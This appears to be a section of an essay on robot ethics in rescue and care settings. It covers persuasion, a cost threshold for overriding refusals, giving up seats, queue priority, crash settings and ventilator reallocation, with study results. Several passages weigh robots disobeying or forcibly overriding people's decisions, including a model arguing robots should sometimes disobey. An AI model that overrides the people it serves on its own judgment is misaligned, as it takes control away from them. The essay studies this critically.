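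Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports that in both cases more than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it. Fewer than half thought so if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who said the patient's own robot should always obey said that somebody else's robot never should. Yet respondents were evenly split when the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter.

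The poll was probably not representative, but it reveals a confusion about ownership. Owning a robot gives Emma a right to use it, and a hospital that lends her one may reasonably refuse to supply alcohol, but she is equally dependent on the robot in both cases. If she can't reach the cupboard, the robot's refusal keeps the alcohol out of her reach, whoever bought the robot. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice, with some "caring rhetoric", and then obey. Another wanted the patient and doctor to programme it together. The second idea is better, because Emma could decide while sober how she wants the robot to treat her later requests.

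### Persuasion and command

Persuasion leaves a decision with the person only if it works by giving her reasons, and robots can also influence people in other ways. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that a social robot seems to be both a companion and a calculating computer, which gives it an unusual authority that can undermine informed consent. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) adds that robots can subtly steer people's decisions by persuasion or nudging. A patient who takes her pill at the third reminder may have changed her mind, or may have given in to a machine she assumes knows better.

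A therapist in Zhong and Schmiedel's study said staff always try to motivate a reluctant resident at least twice, and then judge whether two more sentences might help. The therapist wondered whether a robot could recognise such nuances. A robot that can't tell hesitation from refusal should probably give up sooner than a human would.

People disagree about how much pressure a robot should put on patients. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* reviews one study whose participants thought a robot should never have authority to judge patients, and another whose participants welcomed mild social pressure to do their exercises. In a third study, some people wanted a robot to make patients take their medicine, perhaps using the doctor's voice. Using the doctor's voice seems worse than insisting, because a patient could think her doctor was speaking.

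Robots have less time to be tactful in an evacuation. People often assume an alarm is false. When the World Trade Center was bombed in 1993, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Wagner therefore wants evacuation robots to behave like authority figures, with police-style lights, forceful gestures and commands. He argues that because a robot is trying to save people's lives, it may demand that they leave, but that threatening those who refuse is probably unethical. He also rules out most lies and exaggeration. A robot might sometimes withhold distressing news, as first responders do when they avoid telling someone in danger that a relative has died.

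Commands are better distinguished from threats by the consequences of refusing than by their good purpose, since a threat might save lives too. Someone can ignore a command and remain where she is, while a threat imposes a penalty for staying. But police lights on a robot may lead people to think that the law requires them to obey, in which case the command works partly by deception. The robot could avoid this by saying who sent it.

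Wagner also wants robots to keep conversations short and avoid question-and-answer sessions, but he hopes they will explain why people should leave and try a different explanation if the first one fails. A robot can do both if it gives reasons only to people who hesitate. It can say "There is smoke on the floor below" in two seconds, and the person can use that information to decide whether to leave.

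It is unclear how much commands add to people's tendency to follow a robot. In a virtual experiment that Wagner describes, a robot guided people to a meeting room, sometimes making mistakes on the way. When an emergency broke out, the robot offered to guide them to an exit, leading them all the way or directing them towards another robot. In some versions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage who followed.

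| What the person had seen | Robot leads all the way | Robot directs to another robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake but no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd but no mistake | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

In a simulated evacuation, three-quarters of people followed a robot that had only offered to take them, so staying with people may matter more than sounding authoritative. But the experiment didn't compare offers with commands, and people may respond differently in a real fire. More compliance isn't always better either, because Wagner's group has also found that people trust evacuation robots too much.

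### A threshold for overriding

When persuasion fails, a robot that doubts someone's competence has to act without knowing whether the doubt is correct. One approach is to minimise the expected cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the person is incompetent, *A* the cost of wrongly overriding a competent person and *H* the cost of wrongly obeying an incompetent one. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and obeying has an expected cost of *pH*. The robot should therefore override when:

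*p* > *A* / (*A* + *H*)

If *H* is nine times *A*, the threshold is 10%. If the flood has a one in three chance of reaching the man, *H* falls to three times *A* and the threshold rises to 25%. The threshold also depends on what the robot does. Asking one more question might burden a competent person only a tenth as much as carrying them out, which would lower the threshold for asking to about 1%.

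When a person refuses rescue, the robot can ask what will happen if they stay, and the answer can change its decision. Suppose that 5% of people who refuse are incompetent, and that 80% of them give a confused answer, as do 10% of competent people, perhaps because of noise or fright. A clear answer lowers the probability of incompetence to about 1%, so the robot obeys. A confused answer raises it to about 30%, so the robot overrides the refusal, although about 70% of the people it carries out for this reason are competent.

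*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) supports the same approach with a mathematical model. A robot learns what a person values from her orders, then chooses the action that seems best for her. The best possible robot would obey every order only if the person were perfectly rational. Since nobody is, a robot designed to maximise what a person values will sometimes disobey her. But the model treats an order only as evidence of what would be good for the person, and leaves out the possibility that she has a right to make her own decisions, even bad ones.

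Defenders of autonomy reject the calculation for a similar reason: in practice, people would lose the right to refuse when the most was at stake. As *H* grows, the doubt about competence that a robot needs to override someone approaches zero. If obeying an incompetent person would be 99 times as bad as overriding a competent one, a 1% doubt is enough, and hardly anyone could prove their competence to that standard while standing in cold water. A robot using the formula would never override someone it knew to be competent, but no robot ever knows this for certain.

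The calculation also burdens some people to protect others. At a 10% threshold, a robot could override nine competent people for every incompetent person it protects. Each of the nine could complain that the robot used force on her because other people who sound like her are confused. Taurek would point out that adding up the benefits doesn't answer that complaint.

Hooker gives a more abstract argument for treating autonomy as a constraint. If I violate someone's autonomy for certain reasons, that person could conceivably have the same reasons for violating mine. I would then be endorsing the violation of my own autonomy, which Hooker considers incoherent. That doesn't seem to follow, because a designer could consistently accept that robots should carry her out too if she ever gave a confused answer in a flood. Hooker could reply that her acceptance amounts to consent, so the robot would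 not be violating her autonomy. The argument would then apply only to people who haven't accepted such a rule, and the designer can't assume that the man in the house has accepted it.

Even if a robot must never override a competent person, it still needs a rule for people whose competence is in doubt. If it had to be more than 50% sure that someone was incompetent, it would let a person who refused rescue drown despite a 40% chance that she was delirious. The most defensible compromise is to let the robot rely freely on the calculation when deciding whether to ask questions, give warnings or call for human help, but to require much stronger evidence for force than the harms alone would suggest. The calculation can't determine how much stronger that evidence should be, because that is a moral judgement.

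### How people judge forced treatment

Experiments on forced medication suggest that many people object more when a robot uses force than when a human does. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) begins with interviews of thirty residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish care homes. The residents heard a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

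When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, some residents thought force by a human would be worse because she would know what she was doing. Many others said a patient could at least ask her for reasons or appeal to her sympathy. They insisted that the robot couldn't be responsible, and about two-thirds blamed the supervising doctor or the programmer.

The team then ran four experiments. The abstract gives a total of 2,150 participants, but the samples in the main analyses add up to 1,883. Participants read a story set in 2035, in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure that a patient takes her medicine. The nurse has information suggesting that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. Participants rated the nurse's conduct on a seven-point scale.

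| Experiment | People analysed | What else varied |
|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing |
| Online | 981 | Whether colleagues considered the nurse competent |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was human or an AI |

In all four, participants judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human who did. In the first three, the gap was between about 0.6 and 1 point. The gap remained when participants read that the robot was good at its job, and when the patient survived. When the nurse respected the refusal, participants usually judged the robot and the human similarly. They generally approved more of respecting the refusal than of using force. One exception was an incompetent human nurse, whom they preferred to see follow orders.

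These results are consistent, but they concern a narrow choice. The medicine wasn't essential, so they are weak evidence about how people would judge a robot that pulls someone out of a flood. Respecting the patient always meant disobeying the doctor, which makes it hard to tell how much participants valued her autonomy and how much they liked a robot that questions orders. The nurse also had no option between force and giving up. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems suggesting that such details matter. In that work, people's ratings of a care robot depended on whether it repeated a request or used force, and on whether the patient had acute schizophrenia or slightly poor eyesight.

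In another experiment, the nurse used words instead of physical force. The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a patient with no cognitive problems who refuses an unpleasant medicine. A human or robot nurse explains either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it, then either accepts her decision or tells her that she will have to take it. Participants again preferred the nurse who accepted her decision (5.16 against 4.54 out of 7), but they judged the robot no more harshly than the human. People may object more to a robot using physical force than to a robot telling a patient what to do, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

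The nurse who accepted the refusal also seemed much warmer (4.88 against 3.39), but slightly less competent (4.83 against 5.14) and less trustworthy (5.11 against 5.37). The difference in trust appeared only when the nurse had described the medicine's benefits. A company that tuned its robots to seem competent and trustworthy could therefore end up making them more overbearing.

If people object to robots mainly for violating autonomy, they should object less when a robot does what the patient asks. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues partly tested this in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025). Across eight experiments with 5,837 people, participants generally approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support from an unconscious patient than when a human doctor did, even if the AI only gave advice.

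One experiment featured a conscious, terminally ill man who repeatedly said that he did not want to suffer any more. In its four versions, the doctor never started the respirator, switched it off, gave him pain relief that also killed him, or sedated him until he died. The gap between human and robot was no longer statistically significant when the doctor switched off the respirator, but it remained in the other three versions, including the lethal sedation. The paper's abstract and AlphaGalileo's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, both give the impression that the gap also disappeared for lethal injections.

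The patient wanted to die in all four versions, so his request alone can't close the gap. Even for the respirator, the estimated difference was 0.29 points in the human's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so a sizeable gap may have remained. A robot that follows a patient's wishes avoids one serious objection, but some people apparently still don't want a machine to carry them out.

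## Refusing help, giving up a place and demanding priority

A dying man who asks a doctor to switch off his respirator is deciding about his own treatment. If it is the hospital's only respirator and another patient needs it, his decision also gives that patient a chance to live. Other choices redirect scarce help more openly, as when someone gives a friend their place in a lifeboat or insists on boarding first.

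Suppose a robot boat with one passenger seat is evacuating ten people from a flooded street. Each trip takes fifteen minutes, and the water may rise too fast for the robot to rescue all ten. The robot has ranked them by how urgently they need to leave. Ruth is first because her bottled oxygen is running out. Omar, who has a badly broken leg, is second. Ruth's healthy adult son, Daniel, is last.

If Ruth says she is staying, her consent seems to remove any conflict between fairness and autonomy:

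1. An allocation is unfair only if it denies somebody's claim its due.
2. A claim belongs to the person who holds it, and that person can waive it by a competent, informed and uncoerced decision.
3. Ruth has waived her claim to the seat, so the robot does not treat her unfairly by leaving without her.
4. Her choice takes nothing from other people that they were due.
5. The robot can therefore do as she asks without being unfair to anyone.

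This argument works only if everyone whose claim gives way has agreed to it. The table applies it to five choices.

| Choice | Whose claim gives way | Has that person agreed? | Does consent remove the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth refuses rescue | Ruth's | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth gives her seat to whoever is next | Ruth's | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth gives her seat to Daniel | Ruth's, and arguably Omar's | Ruth has, but Omar hasn't | Disputed |
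| The boat's owner demands the first trip | Ruth's | No | No |
| The robot removes Ruth from her seat to make room for a new arrival | Ruth's | No | No |

When Ruth refuses rescue, Omar and everyone behind him leave fifteen minutes sooner. Forcing her into the boat would violate her autonomy and make nine other people wait longer.

The effect on Omar is the same whether Ruth says "I'm not going" or "take him first." The robot still has to tell these choices apart, because in the second case she gives up only one trip and still wants to leave. If it confused them, it might take her off its list when she has little oxygen left. The safer default is to come back for her on the second trip and ask again.

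People sometimes give up a place because they think doing so is fair. *One and done?*, an article on repeat transplants, describes two patients of similar health and age who need the same organ, one of whom has had a transplant before. It raises the possibility that this patient might consider letting the other have the organ. If she did give up her place, that would correct for her earlier transplant, which many allocation rules ignore.

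The argument also applies to the river rescue in *I, Robot*. If Spooner shouts from his sinking car that the robot should save Sarah, obeying him is no more unfair than obeying the woman in the stairwell. Sarah is the only other person in the water, so she is next whatever he says. It is less clear that his waiver is valid, because he has only seconds to think and may not know how poor her odds are. His later remark that her 11% chance was "more than enough" suggests that knowing the odds would not have changed his mind.

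If a third car held a boy with a 40% chance of survival, Spooner's "save the girl" would both waive his own rescue and nominate the girl to be saved instead. He can give up his own rescue, but it is doubtful that he can choose between the two children.

### Naming who goes next

Ruth also makes a nomination if she tells the robot to give her seat to Daniel. The table shows when the others would leave, assuming Ruth stays behind unless she takes the first seat.

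| Passenger | Ruth takes the seat | Ruth gives it to whoever is next | Ruth gives it to Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Trip 2 | Trip 1 | Trip 2 |
| The seven people after Omar | Trips 3–9 | Trips 2–8 | Trips 3–9 |
| Daniel | Trip 10 | Trip 9 | Trip 1 |

Omar is no worse off than if Ruth had gone herself, but he leaves fifteen minutes later than if she had stepped aside. The dispute is about which comparison matters. If a waiver can transfer a claim, Daniel now has Ruth's, and Omar has lost nothing he was due. If it only removes her claim, Omar's is the strongest left and the robot should take him.

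The second view fits the reason for the ranking better. Omar was behind Ruth because her oxygen was running out, which is no reason for him to wait behind a healthy man. If the queue were based only on arrival time, a swap between Ruth and Daniel would be easier to justify, because the order would not depend on need and nobody else's turn would change.

Organ donation is a useful test because some donors choose who benefits. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* distinguishes directed donation, which names a recipient, from conditional donation, which specifies a type of recipient. In 1998 the family of a dead white man in the UK agreed to donate his organs only to white people. The transplant service accepted, and several people benefited. By coincidence, the same patients would have received the organs without the condition, so nobody missed a transplant because of it. After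 an investigation, the Department of Health still banned all conditional donation from the dead, including directed donation, until 2010.

The case suggests that an allocation can be objectionable even if nobody ends up with less. A public service that carries out a racist instruction treats the excluded patients as lesser claimants, whoever gets the organs. Ruth's preference for her son doesn't insult Omar in that way, so any objection to it must rest on other grounds.

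Clinicians interviewed for *Québec health care professionals’ perspectives on organ donation* discussed patients who request medical assistance in dying and want to donate their organs to someone they know. Some objected that this would be unfair to people higher on the waiting list. The interviewers then pointed out that living donors always choose their recipients, and most participants changed their minds. One said that letting the donor choose was "also justice for the person who wants to donate".

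The interviewers overstated their point, since some living donors let the transplant service choose. But the comparison probably persuaded people because a living donor's kidney is her own. She may keep it without wronging anybody on the list, so it seems harsh to forbid her to give it to her niece. Countries differ on whether this reasoning extends to organs donated after death. According to *Directed Organ Donation After Euthanasia*, Belgium and the Netherlands forbid deceased donors and their relatives to choose a recipient, while Canadian practice varies by province.

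Ruth has a weaker case than any of these donors because the seat was never hers. She is more like a patient at the top of the waiting list who turns down a kidney and asks the hospital to give it to her friend. The patient can decline the kidney, but her place on the list doesn't entitle her to choose who gets it next. Organ donation therefore supports the view that people who waive a claim to a shared good lose that claim and don't transfer it to someone else.

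Another objection to letting donors choose their recipients is that it creates a "beauty contest", in which appealing patients attract donors and others do not. Moorlock (2015), in *Directed altruistic living donation*, replies that anyone who criticises donors on this ground must, to be consistent, also criticise other common features of organ donation. Moorlock also questions how much any problem with recipients' behaviour matters when organs are so scarce. Letting a donor choose might provide an organ that nobody would otherwise have had, but letting Ruth choose does not add a seat to the boat, so the point about scarcity does little to support her case.

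Letting Ruth pass her seat to Daniel might still make her more willing to give it up. If she would rather go herself than let Omar have the seat, refusing her request doesn't help Omar. But the seat then goes to Ruth, who needs it most, in line with the ranking. The refusal mainly harms Ruth, who may care more about Daniel's life than her own.

The robot must not trick her, though. She agreed to give the seat to Daniel, so if the robot accepts her waiver and takes Omar without telling her, it is relying on consent she never gave. It should tell her that the seat would go to Omar and let her decide again. The robot could reasonably follow her preference between two people with equal needs, since it would otherwise have to choose at random.

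### Pressure and guilt

If people could pass their seats to relatives, those relatives would have a reason to ask. Daniel, for example, might remind his mother that he has small children. A rule that sends every unused seat to the next person in line protects her a little, because nobody in particular gains by persuading her.

It can't protect Ruth completely. If Omar's brother threatens her, her waiver is invalid and the robot should ignore it. Guilt is harder to judge. Ruth may believe, after careful thought, that an old woman should let younger people go first, or she may have spent years hearing that she is a burden. She could use the same words in either case, and feeling guilty does not by itself make her choice involuntary.

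The robot can check whether her guilt comes from a mistaken belief. If she thinks Omar will die unless he leaves now, it can tell her that he can probably wait for the second trip. It could also ask her, where her family can't hear, whether she would make the same choice if nobody found out. If she would not, she is probably giving in to other people's expectations.

A robot can also create pressure by how it speaks to people. If it announces that there are not enough seats for everyone, it invites those who think least of themselves to volunteer. Canadian policy on donation after euthanasia offers a better model. According to *Directed Organ Donation After Euthanasia*, clinicians should not offer or encourage directed donation, but should consider it case by case if a patient insists. A robot could likewise accept a person's offer to give up a place without suggesting it.

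If it's still unclear whether Ruth means to give up her seat, the robot should hold it for her until it has to leave. Accepting a waiver she didn't mean could kill her, while rejecting a sincere one does little harm because she can still refuse to get in. Holding the seat delays Omar, so the robot can't wait indefinitely.

Waivers that each look valid may still form a troubling pattern. If old and disabled people gave up their seats far more often than others, the evacuation would reproduce a social judgement about whose life matters, even though everyone appeared to consent. A fire service could check the robot's records for this pattern and change how the robot asks.

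### Owners who want to go first

Suppose the boat belongs to a healthy man at the end of the street, who orders it to fetch him before anyone else. He consents to his own rescue, but Ruth has not agreed to wait, so his consent does not justify putting him first. His ownership of the boat might. In Taurek's example, David is permitted to take a drug he owns even though five other people need it, and the boat's owner may have a similar permission to save himself. That permission would almost certainly not cover a second trip for his furniture.

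Property helps even less when an owner's robot needs something that belongs to everyone. Researchers have studied this with lifts. In a scenario from the Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*, a delivery robot reaches a lift that it cannot safely share with the person already there. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) reports a pilot survey in which eight people ranked four responses:

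- Let the person go ahead.
- Stand by the lift and do nothing.
- Announce that it has urgent mail and ask the person to get out.
- Explain that its errand is urgent and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

The survey had twelve versions, which varied whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift or waiting for it, and whether they had empty hands, a heavy load or a wheelchair. When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred the robot to ask whether the person was in a hurry, and they thought doing nothing was worst. When it was not urgent, they wanted the robot to give way and thought refusing to yield was worst. These preferences did not depend on whether the person used a wheelchair.

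The researchers then trained a PR2 robot by rewarding it for choosing the responses favoured in the survey. This demonstrates a method, but eight people are far too few to settle how a robot should treat wheelchair users, who give up more by leaving a lift than people who can take the stairs.

Still, respondents' preference for asking makes sense, because asking lets the person give up their place. The survey didn't establish what the robot should do if that person is also in a hurry.

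In Kim, Kim and colleagues' *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line* (2026), 30 people each met a real delivery robot at a lift that could not take both the person and the robot at once. An experimenter steered the robot. Participants gave each of three encounters a score out of 7.

| What happened | How quick the wait seemed | Robot's sociability | Acceptance of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person arrived first, but the robot boarded first | 3.07 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
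| The robot arrived first, but let the person board | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.20 |
| The person arrived first and boarded first | 5.51 | 5.00 | 5.31 |

People clearly disliked the robot that jumped the queue, and their ratings of the other two encounters did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders want robots to respect the queue but do not need them to give way. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the participant boarded first in both encounters that people liked. Nobody met a robot that arrived first and took its turn, so participants may just have preferred getting the lift.

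The same people also played the customer, ordering a delivery and watching either a video of the robot at the lift or a progress bar. Delivery seemed quicker to those who saw a video, but the robot's behaviour in it made no significant difference. According to the paper's introduction, customers found the polite robots more acceptable and sociable, but in the results they rated the queue-jumping robot's sociability at 5.30 and the yielding robot's at 5.16. All the videos lasted 35 seconds, so customers gained no time when the robot was rude. It is still unknown whether they would demand priority if it sped up their delivery.

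People give a robot more priority when they can see that it represents someone. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, gave 86 people written scenarios and asked how likely they would be to give way. For a telepresence robot, through which a distant person can see and speak, the average likelihood was 14 percentage points higher when a user was connected. For a driverless car competing for a parking space, the average likelihood was 29% when the car was empty and 20 points higher when it was full.

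Babel and colleagues treat this as a bias, because an empty car may be on its way to collect just as many people. They have a point, but people sitting in a car are certainly waiting, whereas an absent owner may not be. The study may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants always read the versions with visible people second, which made the contrast easy to notice.

The researchers also ask whether someone who owns many robots should get many places in a queue. If claims belong to people, they shouldn't, because five robots queuing for the same man's lunch have one claim between them. By the same reasoning, a robot collecting food for a disabled woman who can't leave home should have her full place in the queue, even though nobody can see her. The robot could say whom it is serving, but delivery companies would be tempted to describe every order as urgent.

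### Choosing how a car crashes

Some ethicists think people should be able to set priorities for their own machines in advance. In The Conversation, Jason Millar imagines a driverless car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares the passenger to a cancer patient deciding whether to have chemotherapy. He argues that both face a deeply personal decision about the end of life, and that a designer who makes it for the passenger is guilty of "paternalism by design". Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor later proposed an "ethical knob", which passengers could turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic.

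The medical comparison applies to only half of the knob's range, because a passenger who sets her car to protect her is also deciding for the child, who has waived nothing. Consent could therefore justify a knob that turned from impartial to altruistic, but not one that turned toward self-protection. Even the altruistic setting would be doubtful if her own children were in the back seat, because she would be giving up their safety as well as hers.

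Gogoll and Müller raised a different objection in 2017, that personal settings could leave everyone worse off. Suppose setting a car to protect its passenger lowers her yearly risk of dying by one in a million, but adds three in a million to the combined risk of everyone else. The table uses invented figures to show one person's risk, in deaths per million people a year.

| | All other cars minimise total harm | All other cars protect their passengers |
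|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises total harm | 4 | 7 |
| Her car protects her | 3 | 6 |

Whatever other people choose, she is safer if her car protects her. The same is true for each of them, so they all choose protection and face a risk of 6 when they could have faced 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. To solve it, Gogoll and Müller propose a mandatory setting that minimises harm. People could rationally agree to it as long as it also bound everyone else.

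The dilemma arises only if people choose selfishly, and many probably would. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* cites an American study in which most consumers preferred to buy cars that put their occupants first. Berkey objects that cars that always protected their occupants would be unfair. Driverless cars will probably belong mainly to wealthier people at first, so such cars would shift risk onto poorer people who still drive themselves.

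In one of Berkey's cases, a bus carrying 31 people swerves into a driverless car's lane on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the edge, which amounts to about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe.

Berkey's objection applies earlier than Gogoll and Müller's, while only some people have driverless cars. At that stage, settings that protect a car's occupants may benefit owners while making other people worse off, rather than making everyone worse off. That is harder to justify than a mistake that harms everyone equally, and the owners have no selfish reason to correct it. Berkey concludes that no company should be the first to sell cars that always favour their occupants. Oddly, he thinks that if one company did so, its competitors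 would probably be allowed to follow.

### Taking back a ventilator

The last choice concerns someone who already has the scarce good. Suppose Ruth is in the boat when a neighbour carries out a child who can barely breathe. If she offers the child her seat, her offer removes the conflict. If she doesn't, the robot can't use her consent to justify lifting her out.

Hospitals face this problem when every ventilator is in use. Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, imagines an 83-year-old man on a ventilator and a newly arrived 35-year-old father with much better prospects. Schuster argues that the doctor may not disconnect the older man to save the father. If two patients with equally urgent needs arrived together, however, the doctor could lawfully treat either, because no one can be legally required to do the impossible. Neither family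 could use force to get its relative treated first.

One possible reason is that killing is worse than failing to save. Schuster doubts that this decides the case, because a lawyer could describe switching off the ventilator as merely ceasing to treat the patient. Engineers could even build a machine that stopped unless somebody renewed the treatment every hour. He argues instead that the patient has a "secured legal position", like a shipwrecked passenger who has found a place in a lifeboat. The patient or his relatives will have stopped looking for another hospital because they trusted that he had a ventilator. Schuster allows withdrawal if treatment has become hopeless or the patient is no longer in serious danger.

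This argument from reliance is sensible, but it is weaker if no other hospital had a free ventilator, because the man then lost nothing by ending his search. According to British recommendations that Schuster cites, there is no ethically significant difference between withholding treatment and withdrawing it, other things being equal, and Swiss guidelines call for a review every 48 hours. If arriving first is a poor reason to receive a ventilator, as Persad and colleagues argue, it also seems a poor reason to keep one. So fairness may be a reason to move the ventilator, even though the patient's consent is not.

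In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people when intensive care was scarce. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the resulting law of December 2022 required doctors to choose patients by their current, short-term chance of survival. It also forbade them to take treatment from one patient and give it to another. The law covered only shortages caused at least partly by infectious disease.

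Ärztekammer Bremen, a regional doctors' chamber, had opposed the ban on reallocation since 2022, fearing that it would severely restrict what doctors could do (*Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert*, 2025). A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, argued that the ban made the statute's other triage rules practically irrelevant. This is probably because patients in a pandemic mostly arrive one at a time, so the beds fill up before doctors have to compare patients.

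In an order published on 4 November 2025, the court declared the whole provision void. It found that the law interfered with doctors' occupational freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations, the court reasoned that the law dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to fight one. The court did not decide whether a ban on reallocation was right in substance, and the German states may pass their own rules.

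The German states had not agreed on new rules by June 2026, when their health ministers met. According to the minutes, Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the ministers agreed that a law was needed to protect disabled patients and give doctors legal certainty. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states could pass it or the federal parliament would have to. The end of the statutory ban does not mean that doctors may reallocate ventilators. Schuster's argument rests mainly on the ordinary law of homicide, which the ruling did not change.

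A robot's designers have to decide at what point its help belongs to a particular person. A robot that is still on its way to Ruth can usually turn back for someone in greater need, unless she has turned down other help because it promised to come. The robot could make her less likely to turn down other help by warning her early that it may have to leave for a more urgent case. Hearing the warning doesn't mean she consents to being left, because she may have no other way out, but it gives her a reason to keep calling for help.

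Once Ruth is in the seat, taking it back requires force and puts her in danger again. The robot could first ask her to give it up. With a choking child beside her, she would be under great pressure to agree, but asking would still be gentler than just lifting her out. If she says no, the robot has to weigh the child's need against the wrong of removing her, and it can't rely on anyone's consent to settle the matter.

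## Whether people who caused their own danger have a weaker claim

Some people who need rescue have taken a risk that went wrong. Suppose that during the flood, a competent man in Ruth's street refuses to leave his house because he is sure the water won't get in. The robot respects his decision and leaves. Two hours later he calls for help from the roof, just as a neighbour who never received a warning calls too. If he was free to take the risk, perhaps he should bear the consequences, and the robot should rescue the neighbour first. On this view, respecting people's choices means that fair allocation gives lower priority to those who choose badly.

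The man has not waived his claim. Ruth gave up her seat knowing she would stay behind, whereas he expected never to need one. Anyone who thinks his claim is weaker needs an argument that people can lose part of a claim without meaning to.

### Chosen and unchosen bad luck

The best-known argument that people who caused their own danger have a weaker claim rests on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, while brute luck covers risks that people did not choose, took unwillingly or did not understand. Dworkin thought equality required society to compensate people for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck, provided they had been able to insure themselves.

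Philosophers call this view luck egalitarianism. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes its ideal as a society in which people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they are responsible.

Suppose two drunk people steer a motorboat into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water and drift apart, and a lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the pair. A luck egalitarian could argue as follows:

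1. It is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck they did not choose.
2. It is fair for people to bear the cost of a risk they knowingly took and could have avoided.
3. The boaters are in the water because they took such a risk. The fisherman is there through no choice or fault of his own.
4. The lifeguard cannot save everyone, so sparing the boaters the cost of their choice means imposing it on the fisherman.
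5. The fisherman therefore has a stronger claim to rescue than either boater.

The point about making others bear the consequences of one's choices is persuasive, because if the lifeguard saves the boaters, an innocent man dies as a result of their drinking. It applies less strongly to the man on the roof, who competes with his neighbour for the robot's help but did nothing to put her in danger.

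The claim about choice is shakier. The boaters may have understood the risk when they opened the first bottle but not when they started the engine, and a man who stays in his house may have no car to leave in. Dworkin's condition about insurance also matters, because a public rescue service is arguably already a kind of insurance, which taxpayers fund partly because everyone is careless sometimes. Home insurance usually covers carelessness too, such as a fire started by a forgotten pan.

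Even if the argument works, it compares the fisherman with only one boater at a time. If all three are equally likely to survive a rescue attempt, a lifeguard who adds up claims should save the fisherman over the two boaters only if each boater's claim counts for less than half of his.

### Anderson's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) named luck egalitarianism and attacked it. In one example, an uninsured driver causes an accident through reckless driving and is badly injured. Under luck egalitarianism, if his injuries are bad option luck, meaning the result of a risk he chose to take, justice does not require anyone to help him, and he may be left to die at the roadside. Anderson calls this the abandonment of negligent victims. Leaving him to die because he drove badly would hardly be treating him as an equal. According to a summary by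 Pomona College, Anderson thinks the equality worth caring about is equality in social relationships.

One reply is that society should protect reckless people from their own poor choices, because their capacity to choose well is limited. Anderson doubts that citizens could accept this reasoning and keep their self-respect. The reasoning would be especially insulting to the man on the roof, since the robot left him there because it had judged him competent to decide.

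Society could instead treat negligent victims as they turn up. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* warns that this invites free-riding, because people could skip insurance and still count on help. That worry is more serious for medical bills than for rescue. Having a lifeguard on the beach would lead few people to go boating drunk, since they might still drown.

A more modest reply is that fault only breaks ties and never cancels a claim. A lifeguard with nobody else to save must still rescue the reckless driver. If she can save either a drunk boater or a fisherman, with equal odds, she picks the fisherman, but she saves two drunk boaters over one fisherman because the numbers are no longer equal. This avoids most of Anderson's objection, since someone has to be left behind anyway and the boater would have been helped if there had been time. It also gives fault far less weight than most people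 seem to want.

### The fisherman and the drunken boaters

In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) presented the boating case to 3,752 people in seven experiments and to about 19,000 visitors to a Finnish broadcaster's website in an eighth study.

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers each read one version of the story, in which a human or robot lifeguard saved either the fisherman or the boaters, and rated the decision on a seven-point scale. When the lifeguard was a robot, approval was about one point higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the boaters (d = 0.60, where d is the difference divided by the spread of the ratings). When the lifeguard was human, the difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant (d = 0.17). The gap between these two differences was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

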